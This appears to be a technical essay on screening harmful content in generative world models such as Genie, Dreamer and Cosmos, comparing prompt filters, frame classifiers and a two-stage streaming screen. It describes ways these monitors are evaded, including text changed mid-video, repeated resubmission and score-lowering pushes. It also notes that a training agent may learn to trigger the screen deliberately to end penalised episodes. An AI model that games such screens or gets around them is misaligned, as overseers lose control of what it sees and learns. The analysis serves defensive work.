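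A photograph usually shows only what was in front of the camera, and the world model generates the rest. Genie 3 now also accepts 360-degree panoramas, which give a screen more to inspect because they show the view in every direction from the starting point. The model still generates whatever is hidden from that point. Google's announcement does not describe its method for screening inputs or give a catch rate.

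Dreamer agents start their imagined rollouts from a context instead of a text prompt. In Dreamer 4, every starting context is a stretch of recorded Minecraft play from the fixed dataset, so a team that has screened the dataset has already screened them all. Hafner and colleagues drew half of these sequences from the whole dataset and half from recordings in which a player accomplished one of the 20 tasks. In DreamerV3, rollouts start from the agent's own earlier games, which don't exist when training begins, so a screen has to check them as they arrive.

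Dreamer 4 can generate a world without any starting context. During pretraining, the researchers treated 30% of the videos as separate still images, which taught the model to generate an opening frame without context. They used this ability to compare versions of the model but not to train the agent. If a developer trained an agent in worlds generated this way, there would be no starting context to screen.

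A recorded context also drops out of a rollout fairly quickly. Dreamer 4 uses at most the previous 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play, as context. Once a rollout runs longer than that, no recorded frames remain in the context, and the model predicts each new frame entirely from frames it generated.

### The weights

Nobody can read two billion weights and tell what worlds the model will generate, so developers run the model on a set of test cases and examine the output. Friedrich and colleagues, for example, gave each of their image generators the same 10,000 prompts.

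World-model developers mostly run such tests to measure accuracy. For each version of Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues generated 1,024 videos of 384 frames, with a fixed policy choosing the actions. They compared these with real recordings using the Fréchet Video Distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated video are closer to those of real video. The distance fell from 306 for the simplest design to 57 for the finished one. A developer could run a harm classifier over the same videos, which contain about 393,000 frames. At a sixth of a second per frame, this would take about 18 hours. The result would describe only the worlds that the test policy visited.

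A good accuracy score doesn't establish that a model is safe to train in. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works, explain several ways in which the two can come apart:

- Small errors accumulate over a rollout. A model that is nearly right about the next frame may be badly wrong a minute later.
- A learning agent tends to exploit the places where the model is too optimistic, and an average over all predictions gives little warning of this.
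- A model can discard a fact that rarely affects the reward but matters for safety. Two situations may look identical to a model that predicts reward well, although only one of them is dangerous.

Their hypothetical example is a robot that approaches an obstacle hidden from its view. If the model loses track of the obstacle, it predicts a clear path, and the robot may take that path and discover the obstacle too late to stop. The example shows why an error that barely changes an accuracy score could matter a great deal.

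The choice of weights also affects what happens after an approved starting image. In the test of Minecraft world models described earlier, the human player had the same opening image and instructions in each model but finished 14 of the 16 tasks in Dreamer 4 and none in Lucid.

### One approved start and 10³⁶ routes

Suppose a filter has approved a prompt for an open plain, and an agent starts in the middle of it. Once a second, the agent takes one step north, east, south or west. After one second there are four possible histories, after two seconds 16, and after a minute

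4⁶⁰ = 2¹²⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁶.

Screening a billion of these sequences every second would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, roughly three billion times the age of the universe. Real agents have more than four possible actions. In Dreamer 4, an action is any combination of 23 keys together with one of 121 mouse movements, which makes about a billion possible actions per frame. Four frames, or a fifth of a second, are enough to produce about 10³⁶ sequences.

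These numbers greatly overstate the variety, because many sequences lead to nearly the same views. For example, a step north followed by a step south returns the agent to where it started. In a minute the agent can reach only 2 × 60² + 2 × 60 + 1 = 7,321 spots on the plain. If it looks in each of the four directions from every spot, there are 29,284 views. A classifier that takes a sixth of a second per image could inspect all of them in under an hour and a half.

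That would be a complete check if the plain stayed the same whatever the agent did, as many hand-built game levels nearly do. A generated world is less stable. Genie 3 stores no map, so two routes to the same spot may show different things there. Agents also change their surroundings by digging holes or closing doors. Dreamer 4 generates every new state from random noise, so even the same start and the same 60 actions can produce different frames. The number of experiences that differ in some important way is probably far below 10³⁶ and far above 29,284. The number depends on how strongly the route affects what the model generates.

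Any training run needs only a tiny fraction of these sequences, but testing the likely ones in advance is hard because the policy determines which ones are likely, and training changes the policy. An untrained agent that steps at random on the plain typically ends its minute seven or eight steps from the start. Suppose there is a reward to the east, and the trained agent goes east nine times out of ten and otherwise picks evenly among the other directions. It ends up about 52 steps from the start. The chance that the untrained agent takes at least 54 of its 60 steps to the east is about 3 in 10²⁶. Test rollouts with the untrained agent, however many, would practically never show the region where the trained agent spends most of its time.

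Some training methods limit how far the policy can move. Dreamer 4, for example, penalises the policy for departing from the contractors' behaviour, which makes the likely sequences easier to predict. A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty.

### Actions that the recordings never showed

Hafner and colleagues tested whether the dataset also limits what an agent can do in imagination, as it would if a world model could respond sensibly only to actions it had seen in similar places. They divided the Minecraft recordings into those from the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape of forests, deserts and oceans, and those from the Nether and the End. The Nether is an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End consists of yellow blocks and black towers. Neither looks much like the Overworld.

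The researchers trained a version of the model on video from all three regions, but they supplied the key presses and mouse movements only for the Overworld. They then gave it 320 frames of recorded play from the other two regions, the Nether and the End, along with the actions the player took next, and the model predicted the following 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds.

The researchers compared the predictions with the real frames using two standard measures: PSNR, which works pixel by pixel, and SSIM, which compares local structure such as contrast and edges. They scaled the scores so that 0% matches a model trained without any actions and 100% matches one trained with all of them. The test model reached 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM, so most of its control over actions transferred to places where it had never seen an action.

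In a related experiment, the model trained on all 2,541 hours of video but received actions for only part of it. With 100 hours of actions, it reached 85% on PSNR and 100% on SSIM. With 10 hours, it reached 53% and 75%.

This helps anyone building world models from web video, which has no record of actions. But it also means that auditing the recorded actions doesn't show what an agent will be able to do. Suppose a dataset contains driving on an empty test track, labelled with actions, and unlabelled video of busy streets. If the Minecraft result carries over to realistic video, an agent could drive through the streets in imagination, even though the dataset records no steering there. Screening the starting context also doesn't keep the agent in a screened place. Dreamer 4 can generate a player stepping through a portal, which is how players travel to the Nether, so a rollout that begins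 in a meadow may leave it.

The video seems to matter more than the actions. In an earlier trial, the researchers trained a model on Overworld footage alone, and it predicted Nether scenes poorly. Removing all footage of a kind of place may therefore do more to keep an agent out of such places than removing the recorded actions would. The evidence covers only 0.8 seconds at a time and only actions that human players chose, so it doesn't show how well the model handles a policy that does something no player would try.

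### Edits during a session

A filter that reads only the opening prompt does not screen the changes that a user or a Gemini model makes to a Genie 4 world during a session.

Cao and colleagues measured the effect by changing the text partway through 360 videos. Their generator makes each video in seven chunks, short groups of frames produced in one step, and they changed the text at chunk 2 or 3. The new text was unsafe in 240 videos. In the other 120 it was another benign request, to test whether the change alone led to harmful video. The harm detector flagged 33.8% of the videos switched to unsafe text and 5.0% of those switched to benign text. Because the opening text was benign in every case, a filter that checked only that text would have had no reason to stop any of these videos.

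The 33.8% is lower than it would be if the unsafe text had been there from the start. Of the 374 prompts that openly asked for harm, 292 (78%) produced some. The difference is probably because the generator bases new frames partly on earlier ones, and Cao and colleagues note that its memory still holds the benign opening after the switch. The new text had only a few seconds of video to take effect. It would have much longer in a three-minute session, so the share of edits that lead to harm could well be higher.

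Once a harmful chunk enters this memory, it pulls later chunks toward the same content, and changing the text back does not remove the harm. It is therefore safer to check an edit before it reaches the generator than to withdraw it afterwards. The check takes 0.04 seconds, about as long as one frame at Genie 3's 24 frames a second, so a user would hardly notice it. It also adds little time during training. If a script inserts an event every ten seconds into 10,000 three-minute sessions, the filter checks 180,000 edits, which takes two hours.

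A filter that checks only the text of an edit can't reliably tell whether the edit is safe. "Remove the railing" is harmless if the balcony is empty and dangerous if a child is leaning on the railing, so the filter also needs the opening prompt and all the previous edits. Even that may not be enough. When Cao and colleagues combined details that were harmless separately, their filter blocked 8.3% of the requests while 16.7% of the videos turned out harmful, even though the filter received all the details at once. In a live session, the details arrive one by one. The agent also changes the scene in ways that no text records, such as leaving a door open or leading a person out onto the balcony. A thorough check therefore has to include the current image and be repeated for every edit, because the same words can mean something different half a minute later.

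Genie 3 users can now chain several worlds into one longer journey, and each new world in the chain also needs its own check.

### Trying out a start before the agent learns from it

Another way to screen a start is to let the agent play from it and see what happens before it learns anything. Researchers already do this to find training material of the right difficulty, using a method called unsupervised environment design.

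*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) used it for an agent in small grid worlds made of rooms, doors, keys and coloured objects. A program generated random layouts, called levels, and random instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". When it chose the two independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Most of the others asked for something impossible, such as opening a red door in a level without doors. It can be hard to tell from reading a pair whether it is solvable, because the right key may be in the level but behind the door it opens. The researchers point out that guaranteeing a solution may require solving the problem first.

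Their method instead uses the agent's own attempts. It estimates regret, the difference between the reward the best possible agent would get and the reward this agent gets. Nobody knows what the best possible agent would do, so methods of this kind use a substitute. A common one is

regret ≈ (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ)),

where R_max is the highest reward the agent has ever achieved on this pair, V(oₜ) is the reward it expects at step t, and T is the number of steps. If nobody can solve the pair, R_max stays at zero and the score stays low. If the agent has solved the pair once but doesn't expect to do so again, the score is high. High-scoring pairs go into a store, and in the stricter versions of the method the agent learns only from pairs in the store.

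The share of solvable pairs in the store rose to nearly 100% during training, while an agent trained on random pairs without selection learned to solve almost nothing. The researchers then changed the generator so that instructions mentioned only objects present in the level. This raised the share of generated pairs that were solvable from 2.7% to 83.4%, and the agent without selection then did as well as the others, solving about 92% of the hand-designed test problems. Screening therefore helped a lot when nearly all the generated pairs were unsolvable, but very little when most were solvable. The screen also rejects some solvable pairs, because a very hard pair looks the same as an impossible one until the agent solves it by luck.

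Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, moved the method into a learned world model. They trained the model on a million recorded steps from each of seven simple video games and then froze it. Rollouts start from recorded states, as in Dreamer 4, but the system scores each start by what happened when the agent played from it:

score = (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ max(0, δₖ), with k running from t to the end of the rollout.

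Here δₖ measures how much better step k turned out than the agent expected, and max(0, δₖ) ignores disappointments. The factors γ and λ reduce the weight of later steps. About half the time the agent trains from high-scoring starts, and otherwise the system tries a random start and a random rollout length to look for new ones. Compared with random choice throughout, this raised the average score on unfamiliar levels in all seven games, from 4.11 to 5.78 in Jumper, for example, and from 4.62 to 5.41 in Maze. (These are averages over three training runs.)

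The system's choices changed as the agent improved. In the game CoinRun, it chose rollouts about as long as randomly chosen ones for the first four million of five million training steps, then switched to much longer ones. A judgment of how useful a start is therefore goes out of date, and a judgment of how safe it is may too, since a more capable agent gets into different situations.

Neither project screened for harm, and selecting for learning value could worsen the problem of false physics. If the world model wrongly gives a reward from some starting state, the agent gets more reward than it expected, which raises that state's score and makes the system return to it more often. Güzel and colleagues average several reward predictors and vary the length of the rollouts, which may help, but averaging would not remove a mistake that all the predictors share. The grid worlds don't have this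 problem because their rules come from a hand-written program.

Developers could adapt the method by running a few trial rollouts from each start, checking the images with a harm classifier, and dropping the starts that lead to harm. Rarer harms require more trials. If a start leads to harm in a quarter of its rollouts, 11 trials have a 96% chance of showing it at least once. If it does so in 1% of rollouts, a 95% chance requires 299 trials. Dreamer 4 generates only one training rollout from each context, so screening its contexts to this standard would mean generating about 300 trial rollouts for every training rollout. Developers could avoid most of these trials by testing a random sample of contexts and then looking more closely at those that resemble the harmful ones. They would have to repeat the trials as the policy changed.

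## Screening frames while a world is being generated

Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that the world model Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second, or one every 41.7 milliseconds. A screen that approves every frame before anyone sees it has to check each one within that time. LlavaGuard takes about a sixth of a second per image, and Genie 3 generates four frames in that time.

Four copies of LlavaGuard taking frames in turn could classify all 24 frames each second, but each result would still arrive four frames late. Either the viewer sees frames before they are classified, or the system delays every frame and the world responds to the controls a sixth of a second later. Google already lists camera latency among the problems it is working on in Genie.

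Many video generators produce frames in chunks, which changes how much time there is for screening. A generator that produces 12 frames in one step, for playback at 16 frames a second, gives the screen three quarters of a second per chunk, and a single verdict can cover all 12 frames. But a user's or agent's action affects the picture only from the next chunk onward. *Streaming Autoregressive Video Generation via Diagonal Distillation* (2026) compares generating frames in groups of three with generating them singly in the same system. Groups of three reached 31 frames a second with a latency of 0.37 seconds. Single frames reached only 16.5 frames a second, with worse video, but cut the latency to 0.25 seconds. Genie 3 generates each frame in turn, according to The Decoder, so a screen that reads several frames together would have to wait for all of them to be generated.

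When an agent is in training, screening a frame can take longer than 41.7 milliseconds, because developers can stop the simulated clock during the check and the agent won't notice. The delay does slow training. If checking takes as long as generating, training inside the world takes about twice as long. Developers can also let the agent keep playing and postpone only the learning until the check is finished.

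### Single frames, sampled frames and whole chunks

The easiest way to reduce the work is to skip frames. If a screen inspects k out of every N frames, its chance of inspecting any part of a harmful burst that lasts d frames is at most kd/N. If it inspects one frame in 24, it has at most a 25% chance of catching a six-frame burst (a quarter of a second at 24 frames per second). Inspecting every frame prevents misses caused by skipping.

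Image screens typically score each frame separately and flag a clip if the highest score passes a threshold. This method can't detect harm that depends on the order of events. For example, a series of pictures might show a person on a balcony standing inside the railing, then astride it, then outside. In reverse, the same pictures show someone climbing back to safety. The highest score is the same in either order, so no threshold can separate the dangerous clip from the harmless one.

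*The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies generated clips that conveyed a harmful action but had passed a checker that sampled 8 of their 97 frames. About a third had an unsafe frame among the 89 that the checker skipped. The rest passed even when the researchers scored all 97 frames. The researchers showed clips of this kind to 110 people, who would have blocked 70.6% of them, but only 16.0% of the same clips when their frames were shuffled.

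A model that takes in a whole video may not use the order of its frames. The researchers shuffled the frames of 168 real action clips and gave them to X-CLIP, which scores how well a video matches a text, and the average score changed by 0.00004. A detector designed to read frames in order did better, but its signal is still weak for screening. It scored one of the harmful clips higher than a shuffled one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

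False physics, too, is often visible only across a sequence of frames. Screening a whole chunk at once catches it only if the change happens within that chunk, which usually lasts less than a second.

### A cheap score and an expensive verdict

Cao and colleagues, whose prompt filter results appear above, built and tested a screen for this situation in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*. Their tests concern people watching videos steered by text, and no agent acted in these videos or learned from them.

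The generator is called Self-Forcing. Each of its five-second videos has 81 frames, 9 in the first of the seven chunks and 12 in each of the others. The researchers measure a screen by its exposure:

E = Σₜ hₜ, with t running from ν to min(τ − 1, N).

Here N is the number of chunks, hₜ is the number of harmful frames in chunk t, ν is the first harmful chunk, and τ is the chunk at which the screen stops the video. If the screen never acts, τ is N + 1. Suppose every frame from chunk 3 onward is harmful. A screen that stops the video at chunk 5 has let chunks 3 and 4 through, so E = 24. If it stops at chunk 3, E = 0. A catch rate alone describes a live screen poorly, because a screen that recognises the harm only after the last chunk has a perfect catch rate but an exposure of 60.

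The most accurate detector available to the researchers was a video language model that reads a chunk's frames together. Calling it for every chunk is expensive, so they put a cheap test in front of it. While the generator works on a chunk, it passes the data through a stack of 30 processing blocks. The intermediate numbers in that stack, called the hidden state, already reflect what the chunk will show. Cao and colleagues condense the numbers from block 10 and feed them to a small network, which returns a suspicion score. The screen then runs like this:

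1. The generator finishes the latent states of a chunk, and the small network scores the hidden state.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the decoder turns the chunk into images and the system releases them.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the system decodes the chunk but holds it back, and the video model reads it.
4. If the video model finds harm, the video stops there, with that chunk unreleased. Otherwise the chunk goes out and generation continues.

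Computing the score takes 1.8 milliseconds, about a thousandth of the time needed to generate the chunk. The score is ready before any image is, so the system can act on it before anything is shown. The researchers also tried scoring the finished latent states. Given a harmful chunk and a harmless one, a simple classifier identified the harmful one 86% of the time from the hidden state and 75% of the time from the latent state.

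To set the threshold, the researchers can run the small network over n benign videos and note the highest score in each. They then choose an acceptable rate of false suspicion, α, sort these scores from low to high, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 112 videos and α = 5%, that is the 108th score, so four of the 112 exceed it. A new benign video then has at most a 5% chance of crossing the threshold if it comes from the same mixture as the 112. This limit holds on average over many sets of calibration videos, and the rate for a single set can be higher. In one test with α = 1%, 3.5% of new benign videos crossed the threshold.

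The guarantee limits how often the screen calls the video model, but not how much harm gets through. It may also stop holding during agent training whenever the policy changes, because new benign rollouts may not resemble the calibration set.

For the main comparison, Cao and colleagues chose the threshold so that the video model would read about five frames of an average benign video. They picked it on one half of the videos and tested it on the other half. The threshold can be low because a false alarm only adds one call to the video model. If a high score alone stopped the video, the viewer would lose the rest of it at every false alarm.

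### Results on 599 videos

The comparison used the same 225 benign and 374 openly harmful prompts as the test of the prompt filter. The harmful prompts cover pornography, violence, disturbing imagery and harmful sequences of actions. The first column of numbers gives the average exposure for the harmful prompts.

| Screen | Harmful frames shown, of 81 | Benign videos interrupted | Frames read per benign video |
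|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0.0% | 0 |
| Image moderator, 2 frames a second | 12.10 | 0.9% | 11.0 |
| Image moderator, 16 frames a second | 9.36 | 1.3% | 80.3 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8% | 80.1 |
| Cheap score alone, which stops the video itself | 6.61 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Cheap score, then image detector | 8.26 | 1.3% | 5.1 |
| Cheap score, then video model | 2.35 | 0.4% | 5.3 |
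| Randomly chosen chunks, then video model | 37.20 | 0.9% | 4.8 |

The two-stage screen reads a fifteenth as many benign frames as the video model reading everything, and it lets through about one and a half more harmful frames. The last row shows that the saving comes from choosing which chunks to read, since the video model prevents only a fifth of the exposure when it spends nearly the same budget on random chunks. That is still more than the roughly 6% expected from inspecting 6% of frames at random, because one correct verdict stops the whole video. Lowering the threshold until the video model reads 40 frames per benign video reduces the two-stage screen's exposure to 0.91, which matches reading every chunk and takes half the compute. It can't go lower because the screen only stops chunks that the video model would also stop.

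The image moderator leaves 14.20 harmful frames when it inspects one frame a second, and still leaves 9.36 when it inspects all 16. Some of these get through because it inspects each chunk after releasing it, but holding chunks back until it has inspected them lowers the figure only to 7.27. The image classifiers don't recognise the remaining harm.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the compute-heavy stage must process each chunk as a clip. Frame order explains only part of the video model's advantage, though. A single frame can show pornography that begins partway through a video, yet the image moderator lets through 27.96 frames of it and the video model lets through none. The video model seems to classify content more accurately. It is also faster, taking 322 milliseconds per chunk compared with 2,457 for the image detectors, which run several classifiers on every frame.

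Harm that depends on the order of events was the hardest for every screen. Before screening, the generator showed less of it, with an average of 13.95 frames compared with 54.22 for harm visible in single frames. But at a budget of five benign frames, the two-stage screen left 3.27 frames of order-dependent harm and 2.12 of single-frame harm, because the low-compute score rises later in videos of order-dependent harm. At a budget of 20 or more, order-dependent harm became easier to screen than single-frame harm.

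The figure of 2.35 is somewhat optimistic. It came from a single training run of the small network, and when the researchers retrained the network the same way from three random starting points, exposure ranged from 3.17 to 4.36 frames. They had also trained the network to notice the order of frames within a chunk, but versions without that ability did just as well. Anyone copying the method should expect to let through three or four frames, still about a tenth of what random checking allows.

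### Who decides what counts as harmful

All of these numbers depend on the automatic harm detector, and one of its five components is the video model also used as the second stage. The detector may therefore favour screens that use that model. The researchers checked for this bias in three ways.

They first recounted the harmful frames with the video model removed from the detector, and the ranking stayed the same. The count was 30.36 with no screening, 1.30 with the two-stage screen, and 0.91 with the video model run on every chunk.

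They then had a separate model label all 4,193 chunks. *SafeWatch* (2024) introduces this model as a guard built for video, on the grounds that screening frames one at a time with image tools is slow and inaccurate. By SafeWatch's own standard, far fewer chunks were harmful (22.0%, compared with 38.1%), and the two-stage screen left 0.66 of 28.84 harmful frames. When the researchers adjusted SafeWatch to flag benign chunks as often as their own detector did, it counted 61.29 harmful frames without a screen, 9.85 with the two-stage screen, and 52.70 with random checks. The two-stage screen still did better than random checks, but it left about fifteen times as many harmful frames under this broader definition of harm.

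Finally, 50 people not involved in the research judged 790 chunks without seeing the prompts or the automatic labels, with at least three judgments per chunk. If arguable chunks count as harmful, 96.1% of the chunks the detector flagged were harmful by these judgments, and the detector caught 82.8% of the harmful chunks. For 70 complete videos, the researchers recalculated exposure from the moment most people saw harm. Exposure was 48.6 frames without screening, 39.1 with random checks, 3.1 with the two-stage screen and 1.2 with the video model run on every chunk.

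The human audit is the best evidence in the study, but it is weakest on harm that depends on motion. Participants saw each chunk as six still frames tiled into one image. They could work out some of the motion from the stills, but probably less than from a moving clip.

### Longer videos, other generators and harder requests

A screen fitted to five-second videos from one generator might fail on other videos, so Cao and colleagues tried several changes. The figures report how many harmful frames were shown.

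| Setting | No screen | Two-stage screen | Random checks | Video model on every chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, 81 frames | 46.25 | 2.35 | 37.20 | 0.91 |
| Videos of 249 frames | 134.01 | 8.78 | 116.49 | 2.09 |
| Another version of Self-Forcing | 40.06 | 2.17 | 33.89 | 0.70 |
| LongLive, a separate system | 50.99 | 2.40 | 41.71 | 0.60 |
| Text changed partway through | 10.93 | 6.63 | 9.66 | 1.48 |

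On longer videos, the two-stage screen lets through a slightly larger share of the harm, 6.6% instead of 5.1%. Lowering the threshold cuts the 8.78 frames to 3.76, but the video model then processes about 20 frames of a benign video instead of 7. These videos last under 16 seconds. A three-minute session in Genie 3 has 4,320 frames, 17 times as many, and there is no comparable measurement at that length.

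The screen carried over to LongLive without retraining, but it lost 6.4 benign frames there instead of the intended 5, and adjusting the threshold to reduce that loss raised exposure to 4.23. The transfer is encouraging, but both systems are built on the same video model, Wan 2.1, and the screen's small network reads that model's internal numbers. A world model with a different design, such as Genie or Dreamer 4, would need a newly trained network.

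The screen does much worse when the text changes partway through. The weak part is the hidden-state score, since the video model remains reliable if it reads every chunk. The generator's memory still holds the benign opening, so the images turn harmful before the hidden state has changed enough to be flagged, and the screen calls the video model too late or not at all. An image moderator that checks two frames a second left only 4.02 harmful frames, using about twice the compute. This is the study's most relevant result for Genie 4, which has live edits, and it is unfavourable.

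The screen was also less useful on requests that never name any harm, such as the butcher's shop without power. Across the 509 requests of this kind, the generator showed an average of only 7.91 harmful frames, because most of the videos were harmless. The two-stage screen reduced this to 3.26 and random checks to 6.18, but the image moderator at two frames a second reduced it to 2.08. Unrequested harm is mostly visible in single frames, and the small network had been trained on videos whose prompts asked for harm. Retraining it on about half of the new videos lowered the average on the rest from 3.89 harmful frames to about 2.7. Running the video model on every chunk left 2.03.

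When violence began later in a video, viewers saw 32.34 harmful frames under a schedule that used all its checks on the beginning, compared with 3.71 under the two-stage screen.

Users who keep trying also get more past the screen. Cao and colleagues simulated a user who submits each harmful prompt up to four times and keeps whichever video passes. The two-stage screen let 34% of the prompts through, and total exposure rose from 2.53 frames to 8.28. A training run also gives any weakness in the screen many chances to show, because it starts thousands of rollouts from similar places.

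### Withholding, stopping and rewinding

A screen that detects a harmful chunk still has to do something about it. The generator's memory makes this harder than it sounds. Cao and colleagues describe one step of generation as

(zₜ, Sₜ) = G(εₜ, c, Sₜ₋₁),

where zₜ is the new chunk's latent states, εₜ is the random noise it starts from, c is the text, and S is the memory, a store of intermediate results from earlier chunks. The memory after step t already includes chunk t, and replacing the text changes only c. This is why a harmful scene outlasts a change of text.

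**Withholding** a chunk keeps it from the viewer. At the threshold used in the main test, the system held back an average of 0.44 of the seven chunks in each benign video, for 322 milliseconds each, which adds 0.14 seconds of waiting per video. This delay is hardly noticeable in the researchers' setup, where generating a chunk takes 1.87 seconds. In a real-time system with 0.75 seconds per chunk, each verdict would take 43% of the available time. Withholding alone isn't enough, because the hidden chunk stays in memory and the next chunk will continue from it.

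**Stopping** ends the video at the first chunk confirmed as harmful. The two-stage screen uses this response, the only one that worked well in the tests. The viewer loses the rest of the video, including any harmless parts, but these were usually small, since 91.6% of the chunks after the first harmful one were harmful too.

**Rewinding** tries to save the rest by restoring the memory from before the harmful chunk and generating the chunk again with safe text. Cao and colleagues also pushed the hidden state away from the direction that distinguishes harmful chunks from benign ones, and rewrote the last two chunks in memory as if the safe text had applied to them. They started the new chunk from the same noise as the old one to keep the motion continuous.

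Rewinding failed to remove most of the harmful frames. Pushing the hidden state alone left 40.74 harmful frames out of 46.25, safe text alone left 36.51, and the full combination left 36.03. Stopping the video with the same kind of alarm left 6.09. Checking each regenerated chunk's images before release reduced the number left by rewinding to 25.09, about four times as many as stopping the video left.

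Across 359 attempts with the push, the average suspicion score of the regenerated chunk fell from 9.26 to −5.21, and the score dropped below the alarm threshold in 88% of cases, although the images were mostly still harmful. The researchers had taken the direction of the push from the same numbers that the small network takes as input, so the push lowered the score without changing the scene. A developer who uses a screen to correct a generator therefore needs a separate test, preferably of the images themselves, to find out whether the correction worked.

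The paper doesn't establish why safe text had so little effect. Older chunks in the memory may have kept the scene going, or the reused noise may have fixed the layout. In an agent's world, the policy can also take a different action after a rewind. None of these tests used a different action or fresh noise.

### What changes when the viewer is an agent

A harmful frame hurts a person as soon as it appears, but it hurts an agent only if it changes the agent's policy. Exposure as Cao and colleagues define it therefore overstates the problem if developers can still discard the rollout. It also understates the problem in another way, because ten harmful frames that bring a large reward may teach the agent more than a hundred that bring none.

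Stopping a rollout, unlike stopping a video, has side effects on learning. DreamerV3's formula for the λ-return counts no rewards after an episode ends. If the training code treats a stop by the screen as the end of the episode, a policy that expects further rewards learns to avoid whatever triggers the screen. A rescue robot, for example, might learn to stay away from fires. In a task where the agent loses points every second, it may instead learn to trigger the screen on purpose, because ending early saves points. To avoid both problems, the code can treat the stop as a cutoff rather than the end of the episode and use the critic's estimate in place of the missing rewards, as it does at the end of every 15-step rollout.

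Stopping rollouts also affects some settings more than others. A screen that followed the harm detector perfectly would cut short nearly a quarter of the rollouts in settings such as boxing gyms and slaughterhouses, and hardly any in a meadow.

Screening compute is less of a constraint in training than in a live service. Suppose an agent trains in 10,000 three-minute sessions, generated in chunks of 0.75 seconds. The video model takes 322 milliseconds to check a chunk, so it could check all 2.4 million in about 215 GPU-hours. Generating them in Cao and colleagues' setup would take about 1,250 GPU-hours, so checking every chunk adds roughly a sixth. The two-stage screen was designed for a service with many viewers and little compute for moderation. When training takes place in a world that produces images anyway, checking every chunk with the video model is practical, and it was the most accurate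 option in every test in the table. However, the video model takes up 15.8 gigabytes of memory, more than the generator.

The detector also screened for only four kinds of harmful content, which did not include false physics or badly assigned rewards. The numbers above don't measure how well a similar screen would find either problem.

### Output checks in Project Genie and Cosmos

Google says that its safety screening covers all outputs of Project Genie, the service through which the public uses Genie 3 and Genie 4. Google DeepMind says that Genie 4 has "strict safety guardrails", that it tested the model internally before the preview, and that it first gave access to a small group of trusted testers. Neither gives a catch rate, a false alarm rate or a latency, or says what happens to a session when the screening flags an output. "All outputs" could mean every frame or one frame a second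 from every session. Genie 4 also generates speech, which an image classifier can't check, and Google doesn't describe how it screens sound.

Google runs a general model over generated frames during a session, but for a purpose other than screening. According to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash continuously monitors the scene, splits a goal into steps, and judges from the images whether each step succeeded. The Indian Express likewise describes Gemini as a director that checks frames. This suggests something like the second stage of Cao and colleagues' screen is already practical in an interactive world. Short sessions also help. Mynavi News puts continuous use of Genie 4 at about one minute, which is less than other accounts do. At Genie 3's frame rate, that would be about 1,440 frames.

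Google also puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, on all generated video and audio to identify it as AI-generated. The watermark doesn't screen the content.

NVIDIA has published much more about its own checks. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* describes a guardrail with one stage for prompts and another for video. In the video stage, an image-recognition network condenses each frame into a list of numbers, and a small classifier uses them to label the frame safe or unsafe. If any frame is unsafe, the guardrail flags the whole video. NVIDIA trained the classifier on frames from real videos that a vision-language model had sorted, on videos from its own generators, and on a smaller set that people had labelled. A specialist team also tried to provoke unsafe output with over 10,000 pairs of prompts and videos, and marked the frames where the unsafe content began and ended.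 The paper doesn't report how often the finished system catches unsafe content.

Flagging a video because of one frame is cautious, but false alarms become more likely as the video gets longer. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless frame in a thousand, independently each time, a harmless 81-frame video has an 8% chance of a false alarm, and a harmless three-minute session at 24 frames a second has a 99% chance. Real errors would come in clusters because neighbouring frames look alike, so the rates would be lower. Still, a long session needs a less strict rule, such as requiring several flagged frames in a row or confirmation by a stronger model. The rule also ignores the order of frames, so it can't detect harm that appears only in the sequence.

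The guardrail also edits video, replacing faces larger than 20 by 20 pixels with coarse blocks. NVIDIA presents this as suitable for robots and self-driving cars. Replacing faces is reasonable for privacy, but a driving agent trained on such video would never see which way a nearby pedestrian is looking.

Cosmos runs its second stage, the video check, after the world content has been generated, according to NVIDIA's *cosmos3-nano-reasoner*, a model page that also covers the wider Cosmos family. That works for clips of a fixed length, but an agent acting inside the world would already have received the frames, unless the developers split the output into chunks and held each one back for checking. On the same page, NVIDIA lists the kinds of unsafe content it tests for and describes harmful video from a benign prompt as the hardest to test, because there is no fixed method for producing it.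 Cao and colleagues' 130 requests in risky settings are one attempt at such a method.

Whether the guardrail runs depends on who operates the model. NVIDIA's *Cosmos Guardrail*, the documentation for the first version, says that users cannot disable it. The model page is less categorical. It says that anyone who bypasses or weakens a guardrail loses the licence, and that NVIDIA has less insight into how people use the models after downloading them. On its own servers, NVIDIA can monitor use and refer doubtful output to human reviewers. A team that trains an agent inside a downloaded copy has to do its own moderation.

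## Screening imagined experience that is never turned into images

Every screen in the previous section either had images to inspect or could obtain them. DreamerV3's imagined rollouts consist only of latent states, so an image classifier inside the imagination loop would have nothing to classify. Training the decoder still matters, because reconstructing each recorded image makes the latent states keep what the image shows. Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer's performance depends mostly on this training signal.

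### The number of imagined states

The settings that Hafner and colleagues published for Minecraft give the size of the problem. The agent played 100 million steps. For each of them, training revisited 32 recorded steps (the replay ratio), and each rollout ran for 15 steps:

100,000,000 × 32 × 15 = 4.8 × 10¹⁰

The run produced 48 billion imagined states, or 480 for every step of real play. It took 8.9 days on one graphics processor, which works out to about 62,000 imagined states a second. A video of all the states, decoded into images and played at the game's 20 frames a second, would last 76 years.

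The calculation assumes that a rollout starts from every revisited step. The paper specifies only that rollouts start from replayed inputs, but its description of the critic supports the assumption. When the critic learns from a replayed sequence, it uses the returns of the imagined rollouts that started there as estimates for the sequence's steps, which makes most sense if every step has a rollout. If only one step in each 64-step sequence had one, the total would fall to 750 million.

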